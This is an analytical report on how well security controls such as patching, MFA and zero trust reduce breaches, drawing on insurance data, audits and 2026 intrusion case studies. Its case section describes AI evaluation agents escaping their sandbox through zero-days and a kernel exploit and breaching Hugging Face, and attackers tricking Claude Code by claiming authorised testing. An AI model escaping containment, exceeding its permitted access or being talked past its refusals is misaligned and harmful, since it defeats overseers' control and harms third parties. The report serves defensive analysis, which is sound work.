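Careful firms adopt many controls at once, so one control can appear to provide protection that comes from the others. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers. Half are careful, with a 1% chance of a claim each year, and half are careless, with a 4% chance. A vendor sells a control that has no effect, and 80% of the careful firms buy it but 20% of the careless ones do.

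| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Expected claims | Claim rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the control | 400 | 100 | 4 + 4 = 8 | 1.6% |
| Without it | 100 | 400 | 1 + 16 = 17 | 3.4% |

Firms without the useless control are 2.1 times as likely to file a claim as firms with it, which is close to what Marsh McLennan found for patching high-severity flaws within a week. An insurer that compared careful firms only with other careful firms would see no difference between those with the control and those without it, but it can't make that comparison because the form doesn't record whether a firm is careful.

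One study in Woods and Seymour's review found that 81% of ransomware victims without MFA paid the ransom, compared with 69% of those with it. MFA doesn't help restore encrypted files, so the victims who had it were presumably better prepared in other ways.

The bias can also make security look harmful. Banks buy a lot of security because criminals attack them so often, so someone making a naive comparison could conclude that security attracts criminals. Woods and Böhme's *SoK* shows how simple comparisons produce spurious results of this kind. This bias may be why two of Marsh McLennan's three MFA questions had ratios of about 0.85, meaning that firms with the control had slightly more claims.

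However, selection cannot produce an effect larger than the hidden difference behind it. In the example, the careless firms are only four times as risky as the careful ones, so selection could not have produced a ratio above four.

That limit can be applied to exposed VPN logins, where the most obvious hidden difference is company size. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* gives Coalition's claim rates as 5.72% for companies with over $100 million in revenue and 1.21% for those under $25 million. That is a ratio of 4.7, so size could in principle account for the whole threefold to fourfold difference. But even if every company without an exposed login page were small, more than half of the exposed companies would have to be large to explain a threefold difference, and about 80% to explain a fourfold one. If one company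 in ten is large, and half of the large companies but only a tenth of the small ones expose a login page, size alone gives a ratio of about 1.9. That would leave part of the difference unexplained, and the login page itself is the natural candidate for the rest.

The British government says that organisations with the controls required by Cyber Essentials, its certification scheme, make 92% fewer insurance claims, a 12.5-fold difference. Certified firms volunteer or want government contracts, so they are probably more careful than average, but they would have to be extremely so to explain the whole difference. However, in their reconstructions of incidents, Badva and colleagues judged the scheme's controls sufficient at the earliest step in only 25 of 45 cases (56%). The scheme most likely does reduce claims, but by much less than 92%.

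### Unchecked answers and missing incidents

Marsh McLennan's figures depend on what organisations say about themselves. Panda, Woods and colleagues (2019), in *Post-Incident Audits on Cyber Insurance Discounts*, interviewed nine British underwriters, the people who decide whom to insure and at what price. Eight used forms that applicants fill in, three used external audits and one on-site audits. Reported controls could earn a discount of up to 25%, which gives applicants a reason to exaggerate, although an insurer that investigates after a claim may refuse to pay.

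Small firms get the least scrutiny. The 12 insurance professionals who talked to Nurse, Axon and colleagues for *The Data that Drives Cyber Insurance* (2020) said that insurers may have only the form to go on, because small customers would go elsewhere if the questions became a burden. The questions can also be badly worded, so a firm that tests its defences every month might truthfully answer no when asked whether it does so quarterly. *Strengthening Cyber Resilience Through Insurance* (Pain and Romanosky, 2026) reports that insurers still have a limited view inside their customers' networks and struggle to tell good risks from bad.

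False answers usually make a good control look less effective. Suppose a control cuts the claim rate from 4% to 1%, but a fifth of the firms that say they have it don't. The apparent rate with the control is then 1.6%, so it seems to reduce claims by a factor of 2.5 instead of 4. Exaggeration and selection therefore bias the estimate in opposite directions, and nobody knows by how much. Scans don't rely on firms' answers, which is another reason to trust the results on exposed logins more than those on hardening.

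Insurers' records also cover only some organisations and incidents. Pain and Romanosky cite estimates that around 10% of small and medium-sized firms worldwide have cyber insurance. A spy who copies documents for four months and leaves may never cause a claim. The records are therefore good evidence about ransomware and fraud, but poor evidence about espionage groups like UNC5221.

At-Bay says every Akira victim that escaped encryption had round-the-clock monitoring, but a buyer can't tell from that how many monitored firms Akira did encrypt. At-Bay also says none of its own monitoring customers made an Akira claim in 2025, but it doesn't give the number of customers. It sells the service, so it has an incentive to report only the favorable half of the comparison.

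### Do the old associations still hold?

All of these comparisons use incidents from before the spring of 2026. Of the controls, patching seems most likely to have changed in value since then. In Rapid7's figures, the median time between a flaw's publication and its addition to CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities fell from 8.5 days to 5. An organisation that patches within seven days of publication would be too late for more than half of those flaws if attackers reached it immediately. Most take longer, which is why fast patching could still halve the claims in 2021. If AI lets attackers reach every exposed organisation in the first few days, patching within a week will be worth less, though patching within a day may be worth more.

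PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in the programming language PHP, is an early test. *PHP2Shell Claims Haven't Arrived. Coalition Says That's The Calm Before The Storm* (Hinton, 2026) reports that the flaws let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in, and that PHP runs about 70% of the websites whose language is known. Amazon saw the first attempts to exploit them four days before the fixes came out on 21 October 2026. A firm that patched a week after the release was exposed for 11 days, compared with 47 for a firm that took 43 days, the median in Verizon's data. Patching sooner cut the time at risk by about three quarters, but it could not protect either firm during the first four days.

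Reducing the attack surface should hold up better, because it doesn't depend on defenders acting before attackers do. An internal PHP application that outsiders couldn't reach was safe from direct attack on the first day, but the company's public website was exposed because a business can't remove that part of its attack surface.

By early November, attack attempts on PHP2Shell had reached the millions, but few claims had arrived. Tiago Henriques, Coalition's chief underwriting officer, expects them later and says the delay is normal. He may be right, because a criminal can break in during October and encrypt the victim's files in December. But Coalition sells both insurance and a risk management service, so it has a commercial interest in predicting more claims.

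Other evidence from 2026 shows no sudden change so far. Hemenway (2026) reported in August, in *Hackers 'Learn in Real Time' As Agentic AI Drives 36% Uptick*, that AI was still speeding up the discovery of flaws more than their exploitation. O'Neill (2026) found in *AI Finding Twice as Many Cyber Flaws in 2026* that the number of flaws discovered in popular products was on course to roughly double in a year, which leaves defenders with far more to patch. Lauren Winchester of the insurer Travelers told Hinton (2026), in *Ransomware Crews Haven't Needed AI To Get In*, that ransomware groups mostly haven't needed AI to find new ways in. Vulnerable VPNs and access bought from other criminals still work well enough.

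*Cyber Insurance Losses Rise As Prices Keep Falling, NAIC Report Shows* (Hinton, 2026) describes US state regulators' figures for 2025. Claims rose 20% but the number of policies rose 33%, so claims per thousand policies fell from about 10.7 to 9.6. That may reflect many new small policies more than better security, since insurers' losses still rose from 48.7% to 53% of premiums. Prices nevertheless fell in early 2026 for the eighth quarter in a row, so insurers were not yet charging for a wave of AI attacks.

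*AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says* (Hinton, 2026) reports that most insurers can't yet track claims that AI caused, and file them under cyber, product liability or other headings. But insurers can find out which controls still work without knowing whether AI wrote the exploit. Coalition and At-Bay already scan their customers, so they could take those that ran PHP on a public server on 17 October, group them by size and by the day they patched, and count the claims a year later. If customers that patched within a day claimed no less often than those that took a month, the old figures for patching speed would no longer be a safe guide.

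## Surveys and audits: zero trust

Insurers' external scans reveal little about zero trust, so most of the evidence comes from surveys and government audits. These show that many organisations have started adopting it and few have finished, but they give very little indication of how many breaches it prevents.

### How the design works

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for NIST, gives the standard description of a zero trust system, which has three main components. A policy engine decides whether to grant a request. A policy administrator carries out the decision by opening or closing the connection. A policy enforcement point, often a gateway in front of an application, blocks all traffic that the engine has not approved.

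The engine checks the account, how its user logged in, and whether the device belongs to the company, is patched and runs only approved software. It can also use the time, the location, the user's past behaviour, the sensitivity of the data and reports of current attacks.

Least privilege limits an account to the access its work requires, so a clerk may be able to read invoices but not change them. Each approval also covers only one session with one application, and the engine can re-evaluate it if something changes during the session.

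Rose and colleagues compare a traditional network to an airport, where passengers go through security once and then mix freely in the terminal. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each gate.

Google built BeyondCorp, the best-known early large deployment of zero trust, and its engineers described it in 2014. Staff could use internal applications from any network without a VPN, and access depended on the user and the device. Aiello (2024), in *Prescriptive Zero Trust*, cites it as a demonstration of zero trust at the scale of a large enterprise. But few organisations have engineers like Google's, so BeyondCorp is weak evidence that others can do the same.

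### A stolen laptop in two networks

Suppose a thief steals a laptop and a note of the password from someone in human resources at a company with a traditional network. The thief logs in to the VPN and gets an address on the internal network. The laptop can now contact the personnel database, the file servers, the engineers' test machines and the login page of the backup system. Many of these require a password, but the thief can try the one on the note, search shared drives for others, or look for a flaw in any of the machines.

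In a zero trust network, when a thief uses an employee's laptop and account to request the personnel database, a program on the laptop sends the request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. If the request comes from abroad at three in the morning, the engine may refuse it or require a second proof of identity. But if it comes from a nearby café at eleven in the morning, the account, device and location all look normal. The engine will then probably approve the request, unless the company always requires a second proof, and the thief can read the personnel records. Rose and colleagues give nearly the same example of an attack that zero trust may not stop.

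The thief can't go on to the backup system, because human resources staff have no permission to use it. Once the owner reports the theft, the company can mark the laptop as stolen. The engine then refuses its requests, and the policy administrator closes any open connection.

The benefit depends heavily on how many applications zero trust covers. Suppose the company has 200 internal applications and this employee needs eight. The employee's stolen account can contact all 200 in the traditional network and eight in the zero trust one, a cut of 96%. If zero trust covers only half of the applications, including four of those eight, the account can still contact the 100 uncovered applications and those four, a cut of 48%.

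### How much organisations have built

The firmest evidence concerns adoption in the US government. DefenseScoop (2024) reports that the Pentagon's 2022 strategy set its agencies a target of at least 91 outcomes by 30 September 2027. By February 2025, the department's 58 components had completed 14% of the activities required for that target, according to the U.S. Army's *'Zero Trust' architecture could prevent adversary data theft, protect warfighters* (2025).

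That was 28 months after the strategy came out, with 31 months left. At the same pace, the components would complete about 30% by the deadline, but the pace could well rise because much early work goes into planning and buying. The deadline still stood in June 2026, when *Army Innovators Automate Path to Zero Trust with Artificial Intelligence* (Hochenberg, 2026) described an AI tool the Army had built to speed up the transition.

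The Pentagon inspector general's *Audit of the DoD’s Compliance with the FY 2022 National Defense Authorization* (DoD OIG, 2025) assessed zero trust plans from 11 of 45 components and found that seven contained everything the law required. Officials gave various reasons for the gaps, including that they first had to find out what equipment they owned. The department also had no finished zero trust policies for weapon systems, infrastructure or operational technology (which includes the systems that run physical equipment).

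GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, found that four of the Pentagon's 24 major IT business programmes had no plan for zero trust by the deadline. Elsewhere in government, officials at 21 of 23 agencies told GAO that they had not fully implemented the network security and data protection functions of a monitoring programme they are supposed to use to support zero trust.

These audits are independent and specific, so they are good evidence that zero trust takes years to implement. They check plans and progress but don't compare breaches before and after adoption.

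The main source on companies is a survey by Gartner (2024), a research and advisory firm. In late 2023, Gartner surveyed 303 security leaders whose organisations had adopted zero trust or planned to. It concluded that a typical strategy covers half or less of an organisation's systems and reduces its overall risk by a quarter or less. Only 16% of respondents expected to cover three quarters or more of their systems, and 35% reported a failure that had disrupted implementation.

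The risk figure is an estimate, not a measured fall in losses. It is still a useful corrective to sales material, since Gartner's audience is largely people who want zero trust to work. Most of the organisations (56%) were adopting zero trust mainly because others call it best practice, so wide adoption is poor evidence that it works.

### What a survey of 138 people can show

Aiello's dissertation is a more direct attempt to connect zero trust with breaches. Aiello surveyed 138 people, mostly in North America, and more than half worked for companies with over $1 billion in revenue. Sixty-one said their organisation had found unauthorised access to its systems or data in the past year.

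Respondents ranked the five controls in each of 11 groups from 1, the highest priority, to 5. Aiello compared the average ranks given by breached and unbreached organisations. The table shows some of the results, including the extremes.

| Control | Average rank, breached | Average rank, not breached | Correlation with breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that stops sensitive data leaving | 3.25 | 3.74 | −0.18 |
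| Filter for staff web traffic | 2.87 | 3.34 | −0.17 |
| Zero trust network access | 1.52 | 1.65 | −0.06 |
| Multi-factor authentication | 2.11 | 2.14 | −0.01 |
| Encryption | 1.87 | 1.77 | +0.04 |
| Fine-grained network segmentation | 2.20 | 1.87 | +0.13 |
| Dashboards for executives | 4.70 | 4.27 | +0.22 |

A correlation ranges from −1 to +1, and zero means no straight-line relationship. The largest one here, for dashboards, accounts for only about 5% of the variation. In the group covering encryption and other data protection, the correlations range from −0.05 to +0.04, so none accounts for more than 0.25%.

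Chance could explain the whole pattern. In a sample of 138, a correlation of about 0.17 or more in either direction occurs by chance roughly one time in 20. Aiello calculated 55 correlations and found three that large, about as many as chance alone would produce.

The direction is also easy to misread because 1 is the top rank, so a negative correlation means that breached organisations gave the control *more* priority. Aiello takes this as a sign that the control may prevent breaches, but it could just as easily mean that organisations start to care about data leaks after they have had one. Taken literally, it would even suggest that organisations get breached more often when they care more about a control.

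Rankings can't measure how well a control works. A respondent can rank a control first without having installed it, and moving one control up the list forces another down. Of the 138 respondents, 136 already used multi-factor authentication, so its rank shows how important they thought it was but not what happens without it.

Another problem is that the breach question covered only unauthorised access the organisation had *identified*, and an organisation with good monitoring will identify more of it. A control that helps defenders notice intruders could therefore look harmful.

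One comparison is based on whether organisations had actually installed a control, in this case software that checks their cloud settings for mistakes. Of the organisations with the software, 29 of 72 (40%) had found unauthorised access, compared with 32 of 66 (48%) without it. A gap of that size easily arises by chance in such a small sample. If the gap were real, a survey would need more than 1,100 organisations to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

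Aiello also sorts organisations into four levels of security maturity and reports that all 61 breached organisations were in the lower two. I don't think this result holds up, though it would be the dissertation's strongest if it did. Each respondent ranked five controls from 1 to 5, which always gives an average of 3, so the rankings can't separate mature organisations from immature ones. Some of the averages behind the levels are also wrong. The dissertation gives executive dashboards an average rank of 2.6, but 95 of the 138 respondents ranked them last, and its own counts give an average of about 4.5.

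Aiello acknowledges that the survey used a convenience sample and had no comparison group of organisations without zero trust. It is a reasonable guide to what security staff consider important, but it is not evidence of whether zero trust reduces breaches.

### A loss estimate paid for by a seller

The most quoted claim about zero trust's benefit comes from Zscaler's *How Much Cyber Loss Can Be Prevented By Using Zero Trust Solutions?* (2025). Zscaler, which sells zero trust products, commissioned Marsh McLennan's cyber risk centre to do the research. The centre searched descriptions of hundreds of thousands of incidents from 2017 to 2023 for words that suggested zero trust would have helped.

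| Judgement | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Zero trust could have helped (upper bound) | 31% |
| Zero trust would not have helped | 23% |
| Too little detail to tell | 46% |

The researchers used a strict set of keywords to get a minimum and a generous set to get a maximum. Zscaler reports only the maximum. The "too little detail" group is also larger than either of the others, so the true share could be well above or below 31%.

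A keyword match is much weaker evidence than the incident trees that Badva and colleagues drew for Cyber Essentials. For example, the keyword search counted attacks by some large ransomware gangs as preventable. It found that zero trust could have helped with up to 60% of incidents in 2023 at companies with revenue above $100 billion, but with almost none at those with revenue below $50 million. Large companies may benefit more, but their incidents may also have longer descriptions, with more words to match.

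Zscaler then takes 31% of an assumed $1.5 trillion in annual global losses from cyber incidents to get $465 billion. The estimate also assumes that the preventable incidents cost as much on average as the others, that every organisation adopts zero trust widely, and that attackers don't change their methods. Zscaler's press release, *Zero Trust Security Reduces Cyber Insurance Claims, Preventing up to $465 Billion* (2025), adds that organisations would also need proper security hygiene, so part of the saving would come from other controls.

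The white paper also says that organisations with properly implemented zero trust tend to have fewer incidents. The keyword search can't support this because it didn't compare organisations with and without zero trust.

None of this work isolates the effect of zero trust on breaches. The Pentagon's slow rollout could make that possible, because its components will finish at different times. Testers could start from the same kind of stolen account in each component, before and after it adopts zero trust, and count the systems they reach.

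### Old systems and exposed gateways

Coverage is often partial for technical reasons rather than because of neglect. An old database, for example, may be unable to work with a gateway of its own. Rose and colleagues suggest putting a group of old systems behind one shared gateway, but they warn that it may not protect each system separately. An intruder who gets through could then move freely among the systems in that group.

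An attacker may also be able to exploit a flaw in the gateway itself before logging in, as UNC5221 did with a VPN appliance. A gateway that serves one application and holds no powerful credentials should expose less than a VPN appliance that opens onto a whole network. But if the company uses the same gateway product everywhere, one flaw may open every gateway.

Service accounts belong to programs, such as a backup program that has to log in at night with nobody present to answer a prompt on a phone. Administrators often give these accounts broad permissions so that nothing breaks, and the policy engine will approve whatever those permissions allow.

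AI agents add many more accounts of this kind. Route Fifty's *From Policy to Practice* presents a survey of 275 IT and security leaders in the US federal government. Almost all agreed that organisations should govern AI like any other identity in a zero trust system, but only 11% had fully integrated AI into theirs, and only 13% enforced their rules consistently across AI agents, applications, devices and cloud services.

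### When the identity provider is breached

Okta, one of the largest identity providers, handles logins for many companies' applications. Its 2023 breach combined several of these weaknesses. According to Okta, an intruder used a service account to get into its customer support system between 28 September and 17 October. An employee had saved the account's password in a personal Google account while using a company laptop.

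The intruder obtained files that 134 customers had sent to Okta for technical support. Some contained session tokens, temporary proofs of login that save the user from logging in again. The intruder used tokens to take over sessions at five customers. A second proof of identity is little help against this, because the real user has already supplied it. A token that works only on the original device would be much harder to reuse.

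Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, was one of the customers affected by the Okta breach. It then replaced thousands of credentials but missed one token and three service accounts, which it wrongly believed were unused. In November, an intruder used them to enter Cloudflare's internal wiki, bug database and source code repository.

The four overlooked credentials gave the intruder access to the systems they were authorised for, but Cloudflare reported that its zero trust tools had limited further movement and that an attempt to reach a server connected to a new data centre had failed. Cloudflare sells those tools, so it had a reason to praise them. But its account is plausible, and it is about as close as the public record comes to showing zero trust at work in a real intrusion.

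The intruder could have done much more damage by breaking into the service that confirms logins and using it to approve false users. Rose and colleagues describe a similar danger inside an organisation, where an attacker who takes over the policy administrator can approve their own access. They recommend logging and auditing every change to these components.

The same components can also stop a company from working, because nobody can open a new session when the policy engine is unreachable. Rose and colleagues suggest running copies in several places, which reduces the risk of an outage but gives defenders more to protect.

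### Can zero trust cope with machine-speed attackers?

Security specialists disagreed in 2026 about whether zero trust is still enough. In April, deSouza made zero trust principles a central part of Google Cloud's advice on AI-written exploits. In June, Andrews (2026) published *In the age of AI-based threats, zero-trust is no longer enough*.

The sceptics' best argument is that short sessions, which are meant to leave a thief too little time to do much, may still leave enough for an AI agent. In Ghifiardi's decoy experiments, one model stole a set of records in about a minute. The table shows the chance that enough of the session remains to finish the theft if an attacker copies a session token at a random moment and can't renew it.

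| Time the theft takes | Eight-hour session | 15-minute session |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 88% | 0% |
| One minute | 99.8% | 93% |

Shortening sessions completely stops attackers who are slow to use a stolen session, but hardly affects those who use it quickly. Reporting a stolen laptop within an hour has the same weakness. Unusual behaviour may also become a less reliable sign of an attack as legitimate AI agents start to make thousands of rapid requests at all hours. A capable model can also look for flaws in the gateway itself, which no access rule can protect against.

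The argument for zero trust is that an attacker can't overcome a missing permission by trying faster or more often. If a human resources account has no permission to use the backup system, the policy engine will refuse its millionth request as it did the first, and it can process requests as fast as an AI agent can send them. The refusal works even if nobody notices the attack. To get further, the attacker needs another account or a flaw to exploit.

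The range trials partly support this. A good zero trust design should remove the reused passwords and over-privileged monitoring tools that attackers relied on there. It should also give no advantage to attackers who appear to be inside the network, as the models did on AISI's hardened range. But the models still had to break the services themselves, so zero trust might only have delayed them.

I think zero trust's defenders are right that restricting permissions helps, but its sceptics are right that AI attackers can act before a short session expires or someone spots odd behaviour. An organisation that relies on those two controls has a real problem, much more so than one that has limited each account to the few systems it needs. Going by Gartner's survey, most organisations have applied neither approach to more than half of their systems, so it is too early for them to choose between zero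 trust and something newer.

Some limits work equally well against fast and slow attackers because they restrict how many records an account can read rather than how long it has access. If the personnel database limits each account to 50 records an hour, copying 10,000 of them through one stolen account takes more than eight days, whether a person or a model makes the requests.

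## Case reports: intrusions carried out with AI

Reports of real intrusions show how controls performed on networks that weren't built for testing, but few give enough detail to judge individual controls. The most detailed reports concern AI agents that escaped from an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Much of the damage there came through a single account with far too many permissions, the kind of weakness that zero trust should remove.

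### How OpenAI's agents got out

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, with its usual filters off, on GPT-5.6 Sol and on an unreleased research model trained to be persistent. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model. Agents stuck on such tasks began looking for the answers elsewhere and guessed that Hugging Face might host them. No person directed the attack. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that roughly 700 agents coordinated.

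| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 June | Agents take over a shared service inside OpenAI's test environment |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes the service offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the evaluations |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet through another flaw |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems |
| 13 July | Hugging Face cuts them off |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the intrusion, without knowing who was behind it |
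| 20 July | OpenAI connects the intrusion to its own agents |

Each task ran in a container with no direct connection to the internet. Agents sometimes had to install software, so the containers could reach a shared service, JFrog's Artifactory, which fetched packages. Artifactory could connect to the internet, and many containers logged in to it with the same credential.

In late June, agents used a zero-day in the service to gain administrator access to it. OpenAI blocked the vulnerable paths and withdrew the shared credential from new work. It restarted the evaluations on 7 July, and by 9 July agents had reached the internet through a different zero-day in the same service.

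OpenAI's outbound network controls, another of the layers, stopped an agent from connecting directly to the internet after it had gained full control of the virtual machine around its container. The controls were close to a hard barrier on the direct route, but the agent then went through the package service, which was badly guarded.

On 20 July, OpenAI removed the package service from this environment and, at first, blocked all outgoing connections. Removing the service reduces the attack surface, so this change should last longer than the 5 July fix, but agents can no longer install whatever they need.

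OpenAI also began to require microVMs after agents escaped from a container on 19 July. The agents had adapted the public exploit for a recently disclosed Linux kernel flaw and used it to take control of the host machine. A sandbox that shares its host's kernel can be expected to fail this way. On the same day, agents running on another unreleased model found key material that earlier agents had left in the package service. They used it to regain administrator access, and the key still worked because nobody had yet noticed the earlier theft.

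### Inside Hugging Face

Hugging Face's main account of the attack is *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), a technical timeline that its engineers published on 27 July. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces the timeline's summary, which divides the attack into two stages. The agents first took over a test application on another company's cloud, then used it as a base to attack the programs Hugging Face uses to process datasets that users upload.

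The test application belonged to a customer of the cloud company Modal, and anyone on the internet could use it without logging in. The agents gained full control of that customer's container. Modal told OpenAI that its own platform and isolation had held, so one sandbox in this chain apparently confined the attack, but the agents needed only a container with an open internet connection.

Hugging Face can't easily close its dataset processing to strangers, because accepting their files is its business. OpenAI's agents uploaded datasets that made the processing programs disclose secrets and, later, run commands. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 of these programs. Less than 13 hours after first doing so, they had administrator access across several clusters (groups of machines managed together).

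The fast part of that climb depended mostly on credentials. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a consultancy's summary, identifies three ordinary misconfigurations behind it:

- A shared account for connecting systems had administrator rights over several clusters because someone had set it up wrongly.
- The key that signs identity tokens was among secrets that a compromised program could read, so the agents could issue valid logins to themselves.
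- A working VPN key was lying in one of the systems they entered, and with it they reached 181 devices on the company's private network.

OpenAI says that agents used Hugging Face's VPN credentials to get around the network restrictions protecting its source code. As in the range trials, network segmentation that admitted anyone with the right credential gave little protection once the attacker had one.

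A narrower credential gave the attacker much less access in the same intrusion. One GPT-5.6 agent obtained a temporary login that belonged to a single machine. The agent could read that machine's own records, but the cluster denied its requests for wider listings and for secrets. This comparison is fairer than most case evidence allows, because the network was the same and the attackers were similar. The narrow credential didn't protect Hugging Face, because other agents had already found credentials with broader rights.

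Hugging Face reports that the only customer content the agents accessed was five datasets, apparently connected with ExploitGym and a similar benchmark, CyberGym. OpenAI's longer list of what the agents reached includes four private code repositories and credentials for the VPN, several cloud accounts and the staff messaging system. The two accounts are consistent because Hugging Face's covers only customer content, but a reader who saw only that one would underestimate how much the agents reached.

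The agents also gained permission to change source code. OpenAI says that they modified a private repository and proposed a change, which was closed before it became part of any product. According to noze, Hugging Face found no unauthorised changes remaining, and its published packages matched their expected fingerprints. Neither account explains whether a control prevented further damage or the agents had no reason to cause it. They were looking for test answers, and an intruder who wanted to spread malware to Hugging Face's users might have kept trying.

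### Alarms that nobody connected

The agents were noisy. Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, an animated replay of the attack, counts 17,613 recovered actions. The agents took 7,677 of these on 11 July alone, an average of one every 11 seconds. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed. Even if each action had only a 0.1% chance of setting off an alarm, 17,613 actions would set off about 18 alarms on average.

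Several of Hugging Face's security tools detected parts of the attack, according to noze, but nothing raised the alerts' priority or combined them into one picture while the agents were still spreading. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits an AI system that sorts the company's alerts with finally exposing the compromise. The agents had entered on a Saturday, and the company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a person within minutes on any day of the week.

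Hugging Face shut the agents out about two and a half days after they got in. That is fast compared with Mandiant's cases, but the agents had started downloading private benchmark files within about a day.

OpenAI had more warning and was slower to respond. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning of the research network. Staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was misusing the package service, and on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. The alarm had worked, and stopping the run then might well have prevented everything that followed. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Its agents first reached Hugging Face's production systems on 11 July, but OpenAI noticed no such activity until an alert on 19 July about its own infrastructure.

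Hugging Face's investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models, but the models' safety filters blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands. The investigators then ran the downloadable GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken days. Hugging Face advises defenders to have such a model ready before an incident. The company has an interest in that conclusion because its business is hosting downloadable models, but any organisation can check whether its usual model blocks such requests by giving it an old incident log.

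None of these accounts reports that a canary token revealed the agents. A false credential would have had a fair chance of exposing them, because they tried the logins they found, including 14 that users had left in a public dataset. The benefit would have depended on whether anyone was monitoring alerts on Saturday night.

### A failure of AI safety or of ordinary security?

OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, and says it showed that such agents can defeat hardened production environments. Horatau (2026), a security engineer, considers it much more ordinary. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, he points out that every agent could reach one shared component with network access, which is a classic isolation failure. OpenAI had not assumed that its sandbox would eventually break, as developers of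 browser sandboxes have for decades.

Horatau has the stronger argument on design. OpenAI had switched off the filters of models that were good at exploiting software, told them to exploit software, and seen them take over the package service two weeks earlier. "Hardened" also overstates how secure the victim was. skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, a personal page of excerpts, quotes the company's own view that the weaknesses were familiar and that a capable human could have exploited them. The weaknesses it lists include unsafe dataset processing, overly broad access and long-lived credentials.

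But a design has to withstand the attacker it actually faces, and the agents found zero-days in the package service faster than OpenAI could respond. This is also the clearest case so far of AI finding zero-days and using them against systems outside a test. A human team with the same access might have found one such flaw and stopped there. Hugging Face seems right that attackers who can try thousands of paths make every forgotten account and old key more dangerous, even when each technique is old.

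The basic facts are unusually well supported because OpenAI and Hugging Face investigated separately. When OpenAI contacted Hugging Face about stolen credentials it had found, Hugging Face had already replaced two of them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server in its own investigation.

OpenAI's judgements are less reliable, because it was responsible for the agents and faced blame. OpenAI stresses in its report that the safeguards in its commercial products would have flagged the behaviour. The chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, joined two people from the evaluator METR at OpenAI for six days, and neither organisation took payment. Their independent review covered how the models behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July. It excluded OpenAI's own investigation and the later compromise of its infrastructure, so nobody independent has published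 an assessment of how well those controls worked.

### Six hundred firewalls

The agents at OpenAI were more capable than anything most criminals had used by then. Earlier in the year, AI had helped an attacker with little skill carry out a large campaign. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) describes how a Russian-speaking attacker got into more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries between 11 January and 18 February, or about 15 a day. Amazon's investigators believe the attacker was one person or a small group after money.

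The attacker used AI-written tools to scan the internet for firewall management pages and try commonly reused passwords. The logins that worked required only a password, and the attacker exploited no flaw in the firewalls. A firewall's configuration file contains VPN passwords in recoverable form and a map of the internal network. The attacker collected these files, logged in to the victims' VPNs, and in several organisations copied every password hash in the domain. The attacker particularly targeted backup servers, which suggests preparation for ransomware, though AWS doesn't report any encryption.

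Throughout, the attacker used at least two commercial AI services to write the scanning and decryption tools, draw up attack plans with estimated success rates, and suggest next steps. Once, the attacker gave a model the complete layout of a victim's network, along with working passwords, and asked how to reach the remaining systems.

A management page unreachable from the internet, a password nobody else uses, and a second proof of identity would each have interrupted the attack at the first step. That fits the insurers' finding that exposed logins are associated with more claims.

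Further inside the victims' networks, the attacker repeatedly failed at anything beyond the simplest automated attacks, according to the attacker's own notes. Victims had patched the services, had closed the ports, or were running an operating system that the exploit didn't work on. The attacker concluded in the notes that one victim's important systems were well protected. AWS says that when the attacker met such defences, they "simply moved on to softer targets".

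The attacker's notes are some of the best field evidence that ordinary hardening works, because the attacker had no reason to promote anyone's product. Amazon's investigators found them on a server the attacker had left open to the public. AWS sells several of the security services its report recommends, but it earns nothing from the report's inexpensive main advice, which is to take management pages off the internet and turn on multi-factor authentication.

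The finding has two limits. A control that makes attackers move on to another target protects its owner but may not reduce the number of victims. The finding also depends on the attacker's abilities. According to AWS, this person couldn't compile custom exploits, work out why an attack had failed, or adapt when conditions differed from the plan. These abilities improved most in the laboratory tests later in 2026. A patched service would still stop a known exploit, but an attacker with a better model would have less reason to give up after the first failure.

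### Espionage with a few human decisions

Anthropic's report of November 2025 describes a more skilled attacker, a Chinese state-sponsored group that used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. By Anthropic's estimate, the AI did 80–90% of the work, from exploring networks to sorting stolen data. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each operation, for example to approve the move from exploration to attack.

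The group had persuaded Claude that the work was authorised security testing, so the model did not refuse it. Anthropic noticed the activity in its usage data, closed the accounts and warned the victims.

Claude's mistakes also slowed the attackers. It sometimes reported passwords that didn't work or presented public information as a secret discovery, so people had to check its results. This was a weakness of one generation of models, and defenders shouldn't rely on it. Decoy credentials can slow attackers in a similar way, because each one gives them another result to verify.

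The report is much less useful on the victims' defences. The group failed at most of its targets, and Anthropic doesn't say what stopped it. The estimate of autonomy also rests on Anthropic's own reading of its logs. The company had reason to show that it catches misuse and to present its model as capable, although admitting that spies had used Claude successfully was not good publicity.

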